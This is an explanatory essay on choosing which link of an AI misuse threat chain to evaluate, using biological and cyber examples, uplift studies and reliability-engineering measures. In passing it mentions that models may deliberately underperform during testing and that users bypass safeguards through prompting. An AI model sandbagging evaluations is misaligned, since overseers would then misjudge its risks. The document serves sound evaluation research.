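# Choosing Which Link of an AI Threat Chain to Test

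## What a threat chain is and what it means to test one link

A threat chain is the series of steps that must all succeed before an AI system contributes to a given serious harm, such as a biological attack or the crippling of a company's network. Evaluators at AI companies, government institutes and outside research groups test AI systems on steps of such chains, and companies use the results to decide whether to release a system and with what safeguards. Ideally, evaluators would test every step in conditions close to real use, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls such test environments intractable. Even a single study in which people attempt a step with and without an AI system can take months to plan, run and analyse (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*), and by then a newer model may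 be on sale. So an evaluator may have the money and time for only one serious study, when the chain has five or ten steps that could be tested.

Each step of the chain is a link. A link holds if the actor gets past that step with the AI system's help; otherwise the chain breaks there. Engineers in high-risk industries use a similar method called event tree analysis. They start from one triggering event and draw a success branch and a failure branch at every later step. A threat chain is the path through such a tree on which the actor succeeds at every step.

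A simple biological chain runs through intent, information, planning and acquisition, laboratory work, and effect. A simple cyber chain runs through reconnaissance, entry, movement through the network, and damage. Published chains usually have more stages. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides the biological chain into six. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) divides the cyber chain into seven, following a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin.

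### Information access and execution

The actor must find, understand or plan something at an information-access link, and carry something out at an execution link, whether at a laboratory bench or on a live network. In the cyber chain, reconnaissance is mostly information access, and entry, movement and damage are execution. The biological chain's "planning and acquisition" link includes both, because planning is information access and obtaining physical items is execution.

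Anterola and colleagues sort their biological stages by the kind of barrier that stops people. The main barrier at the start is a lack of information. The barriers to acquisition and delivery are mainly physical, and the stages between them depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing the work and seldom write down. An AI system that explains everything perfectly may therefore add little to the chance of a completed attack, as long as people rarely get through the physical and tacit stages. Anterola and colleagues consider this reassurance temporary because biological design software and laboratory automation are already weakening those barriers.

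A test of information access is easily mistaken for a test of execution. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes both. Its biology tests covered information access, measuring models' hazardous knowledge and their ability to find errors in written laboratory procedures. Its cyber offence tests reached execution, because models had to gain access to servers and work through an attack unaided. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. That test involved knowledge that usually comes from laboratory work, but it still measured information access, because nobody had to carry out the corrected procedure.

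### The product formula

The arithmetic of a chain is short. Let λ be the number of attempts per year, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the successive links hold. The expected number of completed attacks per year is then

R = λ × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

When R is small, it is approximately the probability of at least one completed attack in a year. Risk modellers multiply R by the harm that one success would cause to get expected harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) bases its models for the research organisation SaferAI on these three terms: how often someone starts an attack, how likely the whole sequence is to succeed, and how much damage follows. It splits the first term, λ, into the number of actors and the number of attempts each one makes, because an AI system might tempt more people to try or let the same people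 try more often. Testing a link does not measure either effect.

The numbers in this example of the biological chain are invented. Intent belongs in the rate of attempts, so we assume that two groups a year form the intent and begin, which leaves four links.

| Link | Probability that it holds | R if that probability halves | R if the link always holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
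| Planning and acquisition | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Laboratory work | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Effect | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The four probabilities multiply to 0.01, so with two attempts a year, R is 0.02, or one completed attack in fifty years. Halving the probability of any one link lowers R to 0.01, whether that probability was high or low to begin with.

The amount by which help can raise R depends on the link. Perfect help with information can raise R only from 0.02 to 0.025, because that link nearly always holds already. Perfect help in the laboratory would raise R tenfold, to 0.2.

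Each probability in the formula is a conditional probability, the chance that a link holds given that every earlier link has held. Suppose that half of all would-be attackers are skilled and pass each of two laboratory steps 90% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and pass each step 10% of the time. Half of all attackers pass the first step. Nine in ten of those are skilled, so 82% of them pass the second step, and 41% of all attackers pass both. Multiplying the 50% pass rates that each step has across all attackers would wrongly give 25%. Anterola and colleagues deal with the same problem by setting their biological probabilities separately for each level of actor. A test of one link should therefore recruit participants who resemble the people who would have reached it, and give them whatever the earlier steps would have produced.

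Some links contain several routes, any one of which is enough. If an attacker can enter a network in two independent ways, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, the probability of entry is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 0.58. Halving the probability of the 0.3 route lowers this only to 0.49. The halving rule applies to whole links, not to single routes within them, so a test that covers one route can leave most of the link unexamined. Anterola and colleagues treat biological acquisition and delivery this way and warn that a model with a single route at each of those stages understates the risk.

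A cruder simplification is that every link either succeeds or fails. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to the SaferAI methodology, acknowledges that reconnaissance arguably cannot fail in some of its scenarios. Its quality still varies, though, and good reconnaissance makes later steps easier. An AI system could therefore matter a great deal at a link whose probability of success is already 1. The benefit would appear in later links, so a test of reconnaissance alone would miss it.

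### What a test of a link measures

A test can measure what the AI system does alone, or how much better a person does with it. Uplift is the gain in an actor's success from using the system, compared with existing tools such as the internet. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that any uplift study compare people working with ordinary tools, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. If 20% of people get past a step with a search engine and 50% get past it with the AI system, the uplift ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.2, or 2.5. If the system alone also succeeds half the time, the people may be doing little more than passing on its output. If people succeed only with the AI system, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

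The appropriate measurement depends partly on the link. A model can attack a simulated network without human help, so testing the model alone can directly measure the execution links of a cyber chain. Testing bench work requires human participants unless a robotic laboratory is available. Such studies can be very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier work, including one wet-laboratory trial with eight participants and another with ten. With so few participants, only a very large difference would stand out from chance.

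If a study counts how many people get past the step, its ratio applies directly in the product formula. An uplift of 2.5 at one link multiplies R by 2.5 if the other links don't change. But many studies measure something else. For example, Anterola and colleagues report Anthropic's expert trials as ratios of raw scores on written protocols. If an actor needs a score of 90 to get past the step, doubling the score from 20 to 40 doesn't help, but raising it from 85 to 95 could.

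Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research organisation RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, that the UK's AI Security Institute uses it only for harmful tasks by bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, found the concept too poorly defined to measure easily. The baseline is also changing. Control groups usually have internet access, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now have AI built in. A control group can therefore get AI help unintentionally, which reduces the measured uplift.

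Running the dangerous step itself would be unethical, and in biology and chemistry it may also be illegal. Bengio and colleagues mention national security law and the two conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons. Evaluators therefore measure a proxy task, a safe substitute for the dangerous one, such as growing low-risk bacteria. The result is evidence about the link only to the extent that the proxy resembles it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that a proxy predicts performance on other, similar tasks, and give the example of requiring it to explain about a quarter of the variation in that performance. That is a modest standard, because it would leave up to three quarters of the variation unexplained, and extrapolating to the dangerous task could add further error.

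### Which link to choose

An evaluator could choose a link by one of three simple rules, each with some support in published work. The first is to test the most uncertain link. Murray and colleagues say that risk models can guide evaluators by showing where the largest uncertainties lie. The second is to test whichever link is cheapest to test. The same group calls uplift studies and expert probing of a model the most comprehensive options, but relies on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that run automatically, because they are inexpensive and widely available. The third is to test the link most likely to break, on the reasoning that one broken link is enough to stop the attack. Rodriguez and colleagues take a similar approach, aiming their evaluations at bottlenecks, the stages that present an attacker with significant hurdles.

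A more complex approach starts from a specific decision and ranks links by value of information, which is how much learning something before making the decision is expected to improve it. Suppose a company estimates R in the example above at 0.02 and would add expensive safeguards if it believed R was greater than 0.05. No finding about the information link alone can change what the company does, since R reaches only 0.025 even if that link always holds. A finding that laboratory work succeeds more than a quarter of the time, rather than a tenth, would raise R above 0.05. The value of a laboratory study then depends on how likely such a finding is, how much the company could trust it, and how bad a wrong decision would be.

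## Fixing the decision and drawing the chain

The laboratory link stood out in the biological example only because the company had a threshold for adding safeguards, an R of 0.05. So before ranking links, an evaluator should write down the decision, who makes it, its threshold, the actor, and the period the answer must cover.

### What to write down first

Murray and colleagues advise evaluators to run the experiments with the highest value of information, which they describe as those that could most increase or decrease the uncertainty around the risk. The problem with this advice is that an evaluator can follow it without naming a decision. Suppose a study narrows the estimated range of R from 0.001–0.04 to 0.01–0.02. The study removes most of the uncertainty, but the company does what it would have done anyway, because both ranges lie below 0.05.

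The decision is a choice between named options, such as releasing a model, adding safeguards or delaying, and the chain has to include whatever those options would change. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* assumes that attackers have full use of the AI system, because users can still bypass even leading models' safeguards through prompting. That chain can't show what a better safeguard would achieve. The remedy is to add a factor for the probability that an actor gets unrestricted access, which the SaferAI team mentions but leaves for later. If R is 0.06 and a safeguard would stop half of all actors, R falls to 0.03. For a company choosing between safeguards, testing that link could be more useful than testing the model's knowledge.

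The decision-maker matters because different people have different options. A company can delay a release, while an outside evaluator may only be able to report a result. The people exposed to the risk may have no say. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) accept that statistics cannot determine how much risk is intolerable.

Jackson and colleagues reviewed the cyber thresholds that AI companies had published and found few that an evaluator could put into a calculation. Most companies used words such as "meaningful" or "significant" and drew a yes-or-no line through a range of probabilities. Among the exceptions, Magic, an AI developer, set one of its thresholds at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs. OpenAI once proposed a doubling of productivity on key cyber tasks but later dropped the figure, and the researchers could not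 establish why. They also criticise companies for comparing each new model with existing AI systems. If a company accepts a 30% rise in risk over the previous model at every release, the risk after five releases will be 3.7 times its original level.

The same review shows that companies choose very different actors. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work. Microsoft's highest level covers both low-skilled attackers and well-resourced experts. An expert may get past an information-access link unaided, so AI help there adds almost nothing, while a novice may get stuck at the same link.

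The SaferAI models cover a period of one year. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, suggests that even a year may be too long for a fixed chain. Attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other, so one representative attack may not represent a year of attacks. The right period also depends on whether the decision is reversible. A company can restrict an online model after six months, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

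For the biological example, the record might read as follows. The company's safety committee will decide whether to release the model with its present safeguards or with expensive additional ones. It will choose the additional ones if R is above 0.05 completed attacks a year. The actors are small groups without state support, and the answer must hold for twelve months.

### Ruling out and ruling in

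Rule-out means showing that the chain breaks at some link, and rule-in means showing that every link holds. A chain is never more likely to succeed than its weakest link, so R can't exceed the number of attempts multiplied by the probability of any one link. With two attempts a year, a study showing that some link holds less than 2.5% of the time would show that R is below 0.05, whatever happened at the other three. By itself, the current estimate of 10% for laboratory work only shows that R is at most 0.2.

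No single result can show that R exceeds 0.05. Even if the information link always holds, R could still be zero because another link never does. For R to exceed 0.05, the four probabilities must multiply to more than 0.025, or about 40% each if they are equal. Evaluators who are 90% sure of their finding at each of the four links can also be only 66% sure that all four findings are right, assuming their possible errors are independent.

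The burden reverses when several routes lead to the same harm. One complete route is enough to rule the harm in, but ruling it out takes a broken link on every route, including routes nobody has thought of. Risk modellers usually allow for those with a "leak" term, an extra probability for whatever the drawing omits. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. Suppose that undrawn routes together succeed in 3% of attempts. At two attempts a year, they alone would give an R of 0.06, so the total would stay above 0.05 even if every drawn route had a broken link.

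Participants in the 2026 workshop had a similar worry about whole sets of scenarios. They thought many current methods in effect give a lower bound on risk, because any set covers only part of the possible attacks. A lower bound is good enough for comparing countermeasures, but a company that wants to claim its model is safe needs an upper bound.

### From scenarios to estimates

The SaferAI method has six steps, and its cyber application shows what each involves in practice.

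The first step is to choose scenarios, each of which combines an actor, a target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues give example categories that could produce 560 combinations. They discard the implausible ones, favour attacks with a track record, and look for cases where AI should make a difference. The cyber team ended up with nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state's hackers. Two pairs of scenarios keep the actor constant and change the size of the target, to see whether AI lets attackers take on bigger targets.

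The second step is to draw the chain. The cyber team used MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to final impact. For each scenario, they kept only the tactics where failure would defeat the attack. Each remaining tactic is a link, though some links cover several actions. An attacker may need to move from one machine to another several times, for example, but the experts gave one probability for all the moves together.

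In the third step, the modellers use incident reports and other historical data to estimate each quantity for a world without useful AI. An expert then reviews each model. To test this review, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer. The team also acknowledges that showing experts a finished model may pull their estimates towards it.

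The fourth step is to choose indicators, the measurements of an AI system from which experts will infer its effect on each link. The cyber team considered about two dozen benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI system for marking. They kept Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that these benchmarks are not directly relevant to some steps, such as social engineering, the manipulation of people. An expert estimating how well a model would help to deceive an employee therefore had to reason from its skill with software. The workshop paper warns of this tendency to quantify what there is data for rather than what is causally relevant.

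To estimate uplift, the cyber team next approached 43 experts for a Delphi study, in which participants make separate estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. Nine agreed to take part. For each of ten quantities, they considered five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated the quantity as if each task were the hardest one the AI system could solve. Each expert therefore made 50 estimates, each with a range and a written reason. Some answers were hard to interpret. One expert gave the same estimate for all five tasks on one quantity, and another gave a figure that was a third of the value without AI.

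Because of the heavy workload, the human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against a small or medium-sized company. Language models simulating experts provided the estimates for the other eight. On the scenario both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

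To save more time, the team did not ask about uplift at any link that already held at least 85% of the time. This is sensible, because even perfect help at a link with a probability of 0.85 can raise R by only 18%.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly picks a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges and multiplies the values, which produces a spread of possible risks. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the estimated risk. Across scenarios, uplift tended to be greatest in gaining entry, running malicious code and causing the final damage, which are all execution links. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, and since most of them come from simulated experts, the ranking of tactics deserves the same caution. The drawing of the chain is more reusable than the numbers. SaferAI has so far tried the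 method in depth only on cyberattacks, although Luca Righetti has built a separate quantitative model of bioterrorism.

### A network built around the threshold

In their threshold paper, Jackson and colleagues start instead with what would make a cyber risk intolerable, such as a model that lets unskilled people attack infrastructure, and break it down into measurable variables. They then connect these variables in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow shows one variable influencing another. Each node has probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. They can then use evidence about one node to recalculate the probabilities of the others.

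The SaferAI models are also Bayesian networks, but sparse ones, in which the probability of each step depends only on success at the previous step and on the benchmark score. Jackson's design can include more influences, such as defenders' measures. The workshop paper, whose authors include the leaders of both projects, contrasts SaferAI's operational detail about particular attacks with the other design's focus on what pushes a whole system across a threshold. For an evaluator, the richer network's most attractive feature is that it could help identify which AI capability, if it advanced unexpectedly, would be most likely to breach the threshold. That is close to identifying which link to test.

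However, a Bayesian network requires many probabilities. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no influences needs eight, and one with ten influences needs 1,024. The network also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues point out that Bayesian networks have worked in fields with few recorded accidents, such as shipping, but they concede that there may not be enough data for a complex network of AI cyber risks. They illustrate the approach with phishing and do not propose a definitive threshold. It is not yet known whether a Bayesian network would rank links better than a simple chain.

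### Splitting a link

How an evaluator draws the chain can change the ranking of its links even when nothing in the world changes. Laboratory work in the biological example has a probability of 0.1. If the evaluator draws it as three successive steps, each with a probability of about 0.46, the three multiply to 0.1 and R is still 0.02.

| Link | R if it always holds, one laboratory link | R if it always holds, three laboratory links |
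|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Planning and acquisition | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Laboratory work | 0.2 | 0.043 for each step |
| Effect | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the first drawing, laboratory work is the link most likely to break and the one where AI help could raise R the most. In the second drawing, both are true of the effect link. None of the three laboratory steps alone can now raise R above 0.05, so a study of only one appears unable to change the company's decision.

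Splitting a link into steps also compounds small errors. If experts estimate each laboratory step at 0.40 instead of 0.46, an error of about 14%, the estimate for the whole link is 0.064 instead of 0.1, an error of 36%.

Splitting a step is still useful because narrow steps are easier to match with a benchmark. Murray and colleagues keep dividing a step until an expert can estimate it, but they stop if further division would introduce more error than it removes. This typically happens when records show how often people get past a step but not how they do it. Experts who estimate fragments may also picture different methods, so their combined estimates describe no real attack. The workshop participants doubted that today's sparse data justify very detailed models.

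For ranking purposes, the evaluator can use the available tests to decide whether the three steps are one link or several. If one laboratory study can take participants through all three, they should count as one link. If each step needs its own study, they should count as separate links, and the evaluator should also consider what two or three of those studies could achieve together.

### Adding a route

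Suppose the actor has a second, independent way past the laboratory link, which works with probability 0.3. The original way works with probability 0.1, so the actor now gets past the link with probability 1 − (0.9 × 0.7), or 0.37. R rises to 0.074, and the company would add its safeguards.

Suppose a study proves that the original way is completely closed. This would have taken R to zero under the old drawing, but under the new one the second way remains, so R is still 0.06 and the company adds the safeguards, as it would have without the study. The effect link is now a better link to test, because an actor must pass it whichever way they came. Finding that its probability was below about 0.17, rather than 0.25, would bring R under 0.05.

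This calculation assumes that an actor can try both ways. Murray and colleagues call that an OR gate and distinguish it from a CHOICE gate, where taking one way rules out the other. For instance, a thief may have two ways to get stolen data out of a building but be able to risk only one attempt. If the actor must choose and picks the better way, the laboratory link holds with probability 0.3, not 0.37. A study that closed the worse way would then not change R.

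### Links that share a capability

The original estimate of 0.02 treats the links as unrelated, but one AI system may help at several of them. Jackson and colleagues note in the workshop paper that an AI model useful for writing malware is probably also useful for avoiding detection. Most current risk models still assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified".

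In the earlier drawing with a single laboratory route, suppose the company doesn't know whether its AI system is strong or weak at practical biology. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is strong. The same ability affects both planning and laboratory work, while the other two links keep their original probabilities.

| AI system | Chance | Planning and acquisition | Laboratory work | R |
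|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.144 |
| Weak | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.032 |

As with the skilled and unskilled attackers earlier, multiplying the averages gives too low a figure, 0.02 instead of 0.032.

The ranking changes too. With unrelated links, a test of planning could never raise R above 0.04, so it could not affect the decision. When the same ability drives both links, a clear finding that planning succeeds 90% of the time would show that the system is strong. R would then be 0.144, and the company would add safeguards without running a laboratory study. This inference holds only if the links do share that ability. If laboratory work depends mainly on manual skill that the system can't supply, success at planning is little evidence of success in the laboratory. An evaluator who uses a planning test as evidence about the laboratory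 should write down the assumption and look for a way to check it.

Drawing every such connection would be impractical in a large model. The workshop paper points out that five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45, that each pair may need its own correlation, and that estimates of these correlations could be too uncertain to be useful. A single shared cause requires fewer estimates. If ten links all depend on whether a system is strong or weak, an evaluator needs two probabilities per link and one for the system, or 21 numbers, compared with 55 for ten separate probabilities and 45 correlations. Murray and colleagues recommend this kind of shared node for causes such as an attacker's skill, and the benchmark scores in their cyber models partly serve the same purpose.

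A shared cause can also come from the testing. Evaluators may get less out of a model than a determined attacker would, or the model may deliberately underperform. Either problem can lower the results at every link together. If four links each come out at 80% of their true value, R comes out at 41% of its true value. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this kind of underestimation would be the most influential parameter in a risk model that included it.

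### Comparing several drawings

Since reasonable people will draw the chain differently, workshop participants leaned towards using several models instead of searching for the best one. Climate scientists and epidemiologists already combine models this way. Jackson and colleagues observe that two risk models can give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the possible countermeasures in the same order, and many decisions depend mainly on that ranking.

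An evaluator can apply the same check to links by drawing the chain two or three ways and ranking the links each time. If the same link always comes first, the choice of drawing hardly matters. Otherwise, the evaluator can look for the assumption that changes which link comes first. In the biological example, laboratory work ranks first when it is drawn as one link but not when it is split into three. The ranking therefore depends on whether a single study could cover all the laboratory steps, and the evaluator can ask the laboratory that would run the study.

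## Comparing three simple rules: most uncertain, cheapest, most likely to break

After drawing a chain, an evaluator could pick a link by rule of thumb instead of modelling further. We need the cost of each test to compare the three rules, and the biological example lacks costs, so we use a new chain with invented numbers and costs in arbitrary units.

| Link | Probability that it holds | Cost of a test |
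|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Planning | 0.7 | 1 |
| Execution | 0.3 | 3 |
| Effect | 0.5 | 20 |

Suppose for now that each link either holds or breaks for the actor in question, and that each probability is the evaluator's degree of belief that the link holds. The four probabilities multiply to 0.09975, so the evaluator thinks there is about a one in ten chance that the whole chain holds. The evaluator might test the information link with an automated set of questions and the execution link with a small laboratory study. The effect link is expensive to test because nobody can safely carry out an attack, so the evaluator would have to rely on indirect evidence.

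Each rule picks a different link. Effect is the most uncertain because its probability is 0.5, midway between impossible and certain. Information is the cheapest to test, and execution is the most likely to break.

### Testing the most uncertain link

A test is of little use if the evaluator can already predict the result. When all the tests cost about the same and are equally trustworthy, testing the most uncertain link at least avoids this problem, because both results are plausible. If the effect link breaks, so does the chain, and if it holds, the probability that the whole chain holds doubles to 0.1995.

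In this example, however, the rule picks the effect link, which the evaluator can hardly test. One study of it costs almost five times as much as testing the other three links combined, and the indirect evidence might still leave the evaluator's belief close to 0.5. This problem may be common, since a link can stay uncertain because nobody has found a good way to test it.

The rule also ranks planning and execution equally, because their probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, are equally far from 0.5. But learning that planning holds would raise the chain's probability by 43%, while learning that execution holds would more than triple it.

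### What "most uncertain" can mean

An evaluator may give an actor a 0.5 probability of getting past a link because they have no idea whether the actor can do it, or because they know from long experience that half of all attempts succeed. In the second case, a study would add almost nothing. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge and randomness that no study can remove. Engineers can learn how much water a levee will withstand, for example, but can't know in advance how high the worst flood will be.

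Rai and Krewski (1998) make a related distinction between uncertainty and variability for risks that are the product of several factors. In a threat chain, differences in skill between attackers are a form of variability. The company can learn from a study what proportion of attackers get past a link, but not which kind of attacker will come next.

It is therefore often more useful to give each link a success rate and ask how well the evaluator knows it. Suppose the evaluator gives a range for each link's rate, with the earlier probability in the middle.

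| Link | Range for the success rate | Width of range | Highest ÷ lowest | Share of log-variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.92–0.98 | 0.06 | 1.07 | 0.1% |
| Planning | 0.45–0.95 | 0.50 | 2.1 | 17% |
| Execution | 0.1–0.5 | 0.40 | 5 | 78% |
| Effect | 0.4–0.6 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 5% |

Planning now has the widest range. Effect, the most uncertain link when measured by closeness to 0.5, comes third. The last column shows how much each link contributes to the uncertainty about the total risk, and execution contributes by far the most.

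That column uses logarithms because the links' success rates multiply. If one link's rate lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another's lies between 0.001 and 0.1, the first range is about twice as wide. But moving from the bottom of the range to the top multiplies the total risk by only 1.5 for the first link, compared with 100 for the second.

On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.5 is a distance of 0.18 and a factor of 100 is a distance of 2, about 11 times as long. Variance, the usual measure of spread, grows with the square of distance. The link estimated at between 0.001 and 0.1 therefore contributes about 129 times as much variance as the other, or more than 99% of the total if these are the only two uncertain links.

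Taking logarithms also turns the product formula into a sum:

log R = log λ + log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

If the uncertainties about the links are independent, their variances add up too, and each link's share is its own variance divided by the total. The shares in the table come from dividing the top of each range by the bottom, taking the logarithm, squaring it, and dividing by the sum of the four squares. For execution, the top divided by the bottom is 5, the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61, and its square is 2.59. The four squares add up to 3.32, so execution's share is 78%. This calculation leaves out uncertainty about λ and assumes that the four ranges have the same shape on a logarithmic scale and are equally likely to contain the true rate.

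Risk analysts have used such measures for decades. Iman and Hora (1990), in *A Robust Measure of Uncertainty Importance*, worked with fault trees, which are diagrams of the failures that could combine to cause an accident. Two of their measures were the expected fall in the variance of the accident's frequency, and in the variance of its logarithm, if analysts resolved the uncertainty about one event. Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, gave desk-calculator formulas for products of factors with lognormal uncertainty, which means that the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve. *Lognormal Distribution*, from the University of Texas, explains that the product of many independent factors also tends towards a lognormal distribution, because its logarithm is a sum of many independent terms.

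The logarithm causes problems at both ends of the scale. A lognormal distribution allows values above 1, which a probability can't have, and this matters most for a link like information. Zero has no logarithm, so if a link might be impossible to pass, its share of log-variance is undefined. The measure therefore doesn't suit links that simply hold or break.

The logarithm also gives a lot of weight to differences between tiny probabilities. If the evaluator lowers the bottom of the execution range from 0.1 to 0.001 and leaves the top at 0.5, execution's share rises from 78% to 98%, but the highest plausible risk stays the same. A company that only wants to know whether the risk is too high gains little from distinguishing a very small risk from an even smaller one.

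### Testing the cheapest link

An evaluator could run the information test 200 times for the price of one effect study. That makes it practical to test every new version of a model and notice when a link that used to break begins to hold. A small organisation may be able to afford only this test. An evaluator who plans several tests can also save money by starting with a cheap one, since a clear break may make the others unnecessary.

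Choosing the cheapest link to test works best when that link is also in serious doubt. The information link has a probability of 0.95, so the evaluator almost knows the result before running the test. Confirming that the link holds would raise the chain's probability only from 0.09975 to 0.105. If the link's probability were 0.5, the same test, at a cost of 0.1, would have an even chance of showing that the chain breaks.

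A reported break would be important, but the evaluator would have good reason to doubt it. Suppose the test detects every real break but also reports a false one in 5% of cases where the link holds. In 1,000 tests, there would be about 50 real breaks and 48 false ones. Because a reported break would be almost as likely to be false as real, the evaluator would need to repeat the test, preferably with a different method.

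There is some evidence that convenience already influences what people measure. Touzet and colleagues find that the parts of AI risk people have quantified depend more on which measurements are available than on clear priorities, though their finding covers public attempts to quantify risk in general and not how evaluators choose links. Still, an evaluator who always tests the cheapest link can measure it more and more precisely while the estimate of the total risk stays about as vague as before. With the ranges above, perfect knowledge of the information link would remove only 0.1% of the log-variance.

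### Testing the link most likely to break

Testing execution makes the most sense when the evaluator wants to rule the harm out, because this link seems to have a 70% chance of breaking. If it holds, the chain's probability rises to 0.3325, the largest increase that a finding about any single link could produce.

Reliability engineers have a measure that leads to the same choice, called Birnbaum importance, which the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in the late 1960s. It is the change in the probability that a system works when one component goes from certain failure to certain success. For a threat chain, it is the change in the chain's total probability when a link goes from certainly breaking to certainly holding.

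If one link in a simple chain is certain to break, the chain's total probability is zero. If that link is certain to hold, the total is the product of the other links' probabilities. The link's Birnbaum importance is therefore that product, which equals the chain's total probability divided by the link's own probability.

| Link | Probability that it holds | Birnbaum importance |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.95 | 0.105 |
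| Planning | 0.7 | 0.1425 |
| Execution | 0.3 | 0.3325 |
| Effect | 0.5 | 0.1995 |

Each link's importance is the same total divided by that link's own probability, so the link with the lowest probability always has the highest importance. A lecture note from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, connects this result with the saying that a chain is no stronger than its weakest link. Execution's importance, 33.25%, is the chance that the other three links all hold, in which case execution alone decides whether the chain holds.

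This is consistent with the earlier finding that halving any link's probability has the same effect on R, because Birnbaum importance compares equal absolute changes in probability, not equal proportional ones. Adding 0.03 to the execution link raises its probability by 10%, while adding 0.03 to the information link raises it by only about 3%.

In the lecture slides *Component Importance*, Rausand recommends using the measure to decide where to collect data. An analyst can start with rough estimates, calculate each component's importance, and then spend most of the available time finding good data on the most important ones. Rausand says extra effort on components with very low importance may be a waste of time. This advice is close to a rule for choosing which link to test.

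However, a link's Birnbaum importance depends only on the other links, so it doesn't reflect how uncertain the link's own estimate is. If a hundred good studies had already shown that execution succeeds 30% of the time, its importance would still be 0.3325, although the evaluator would learn almost nothing from another. Rausand suggests that this uncertainty should perhaps count towards a component's importance.

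An evaluator can include it by multiplying the link's importance by the width of the link's range. The result is how far the total could move if the evaluator learned that link's true success rate. It is 0.133 for execution, 0.071 for planning, 0.040 for effect and 0.006 for information. In this example, ranking the links by their shares of log-variance gives the same order.

The rule also doesn't account for the cost and quality of the test. The execution study costs three times as much as the planning test and may be less reliable, for instance because volunteers might give up sooner than a determined attacker. Suppose the study indicates a break 60% of the time when the link holds and 90% of the time when it breaks. A result indicating a break would then lower the evaluator's belief that execution holds only from 0.3 to 0.22, and the chain's probability would fall from about 0.10 to 0.074.

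Now suppose the planning test gives the right answer nine times out of ten, whether the link holds or breaks. A reported break would lower the evaluator's belief in that link from 0.7 to 0.21 and the chain's probability to 0.029. Planning is less likely to break than execution, but a reported break there would be much more convincing, and the planning test would cost less.

When a link has several routes, the rule selects the least important one. In the earlier network example, each route's importance is the probability that the other fails, so the weaker route has an importance of 0.6 and the stronger 0.7. Rausand shows that the most reliable component is the most important in parallel systems generally. An evaluator who tests the route most likely to break may therefore learn little about whether the attacker can get in.

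Rausand also warns that Birnbaum's formula assumes independent components, so it can give the wrong importance for links that share a capability.

### From importance to a decision

The execution link has the highest Birnbaum importance and the largest share of log-variance, but testing it might still be useless to the company. If the execution rate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 and the other links stay at their middle values, the chain's probability ranges from 0.033 to 0.166. If the company would add safeguards only above 0.2, learning the exact execution rate could not change its decision. Learning any other single rate could not change it either, because the other three links affect the total even less.

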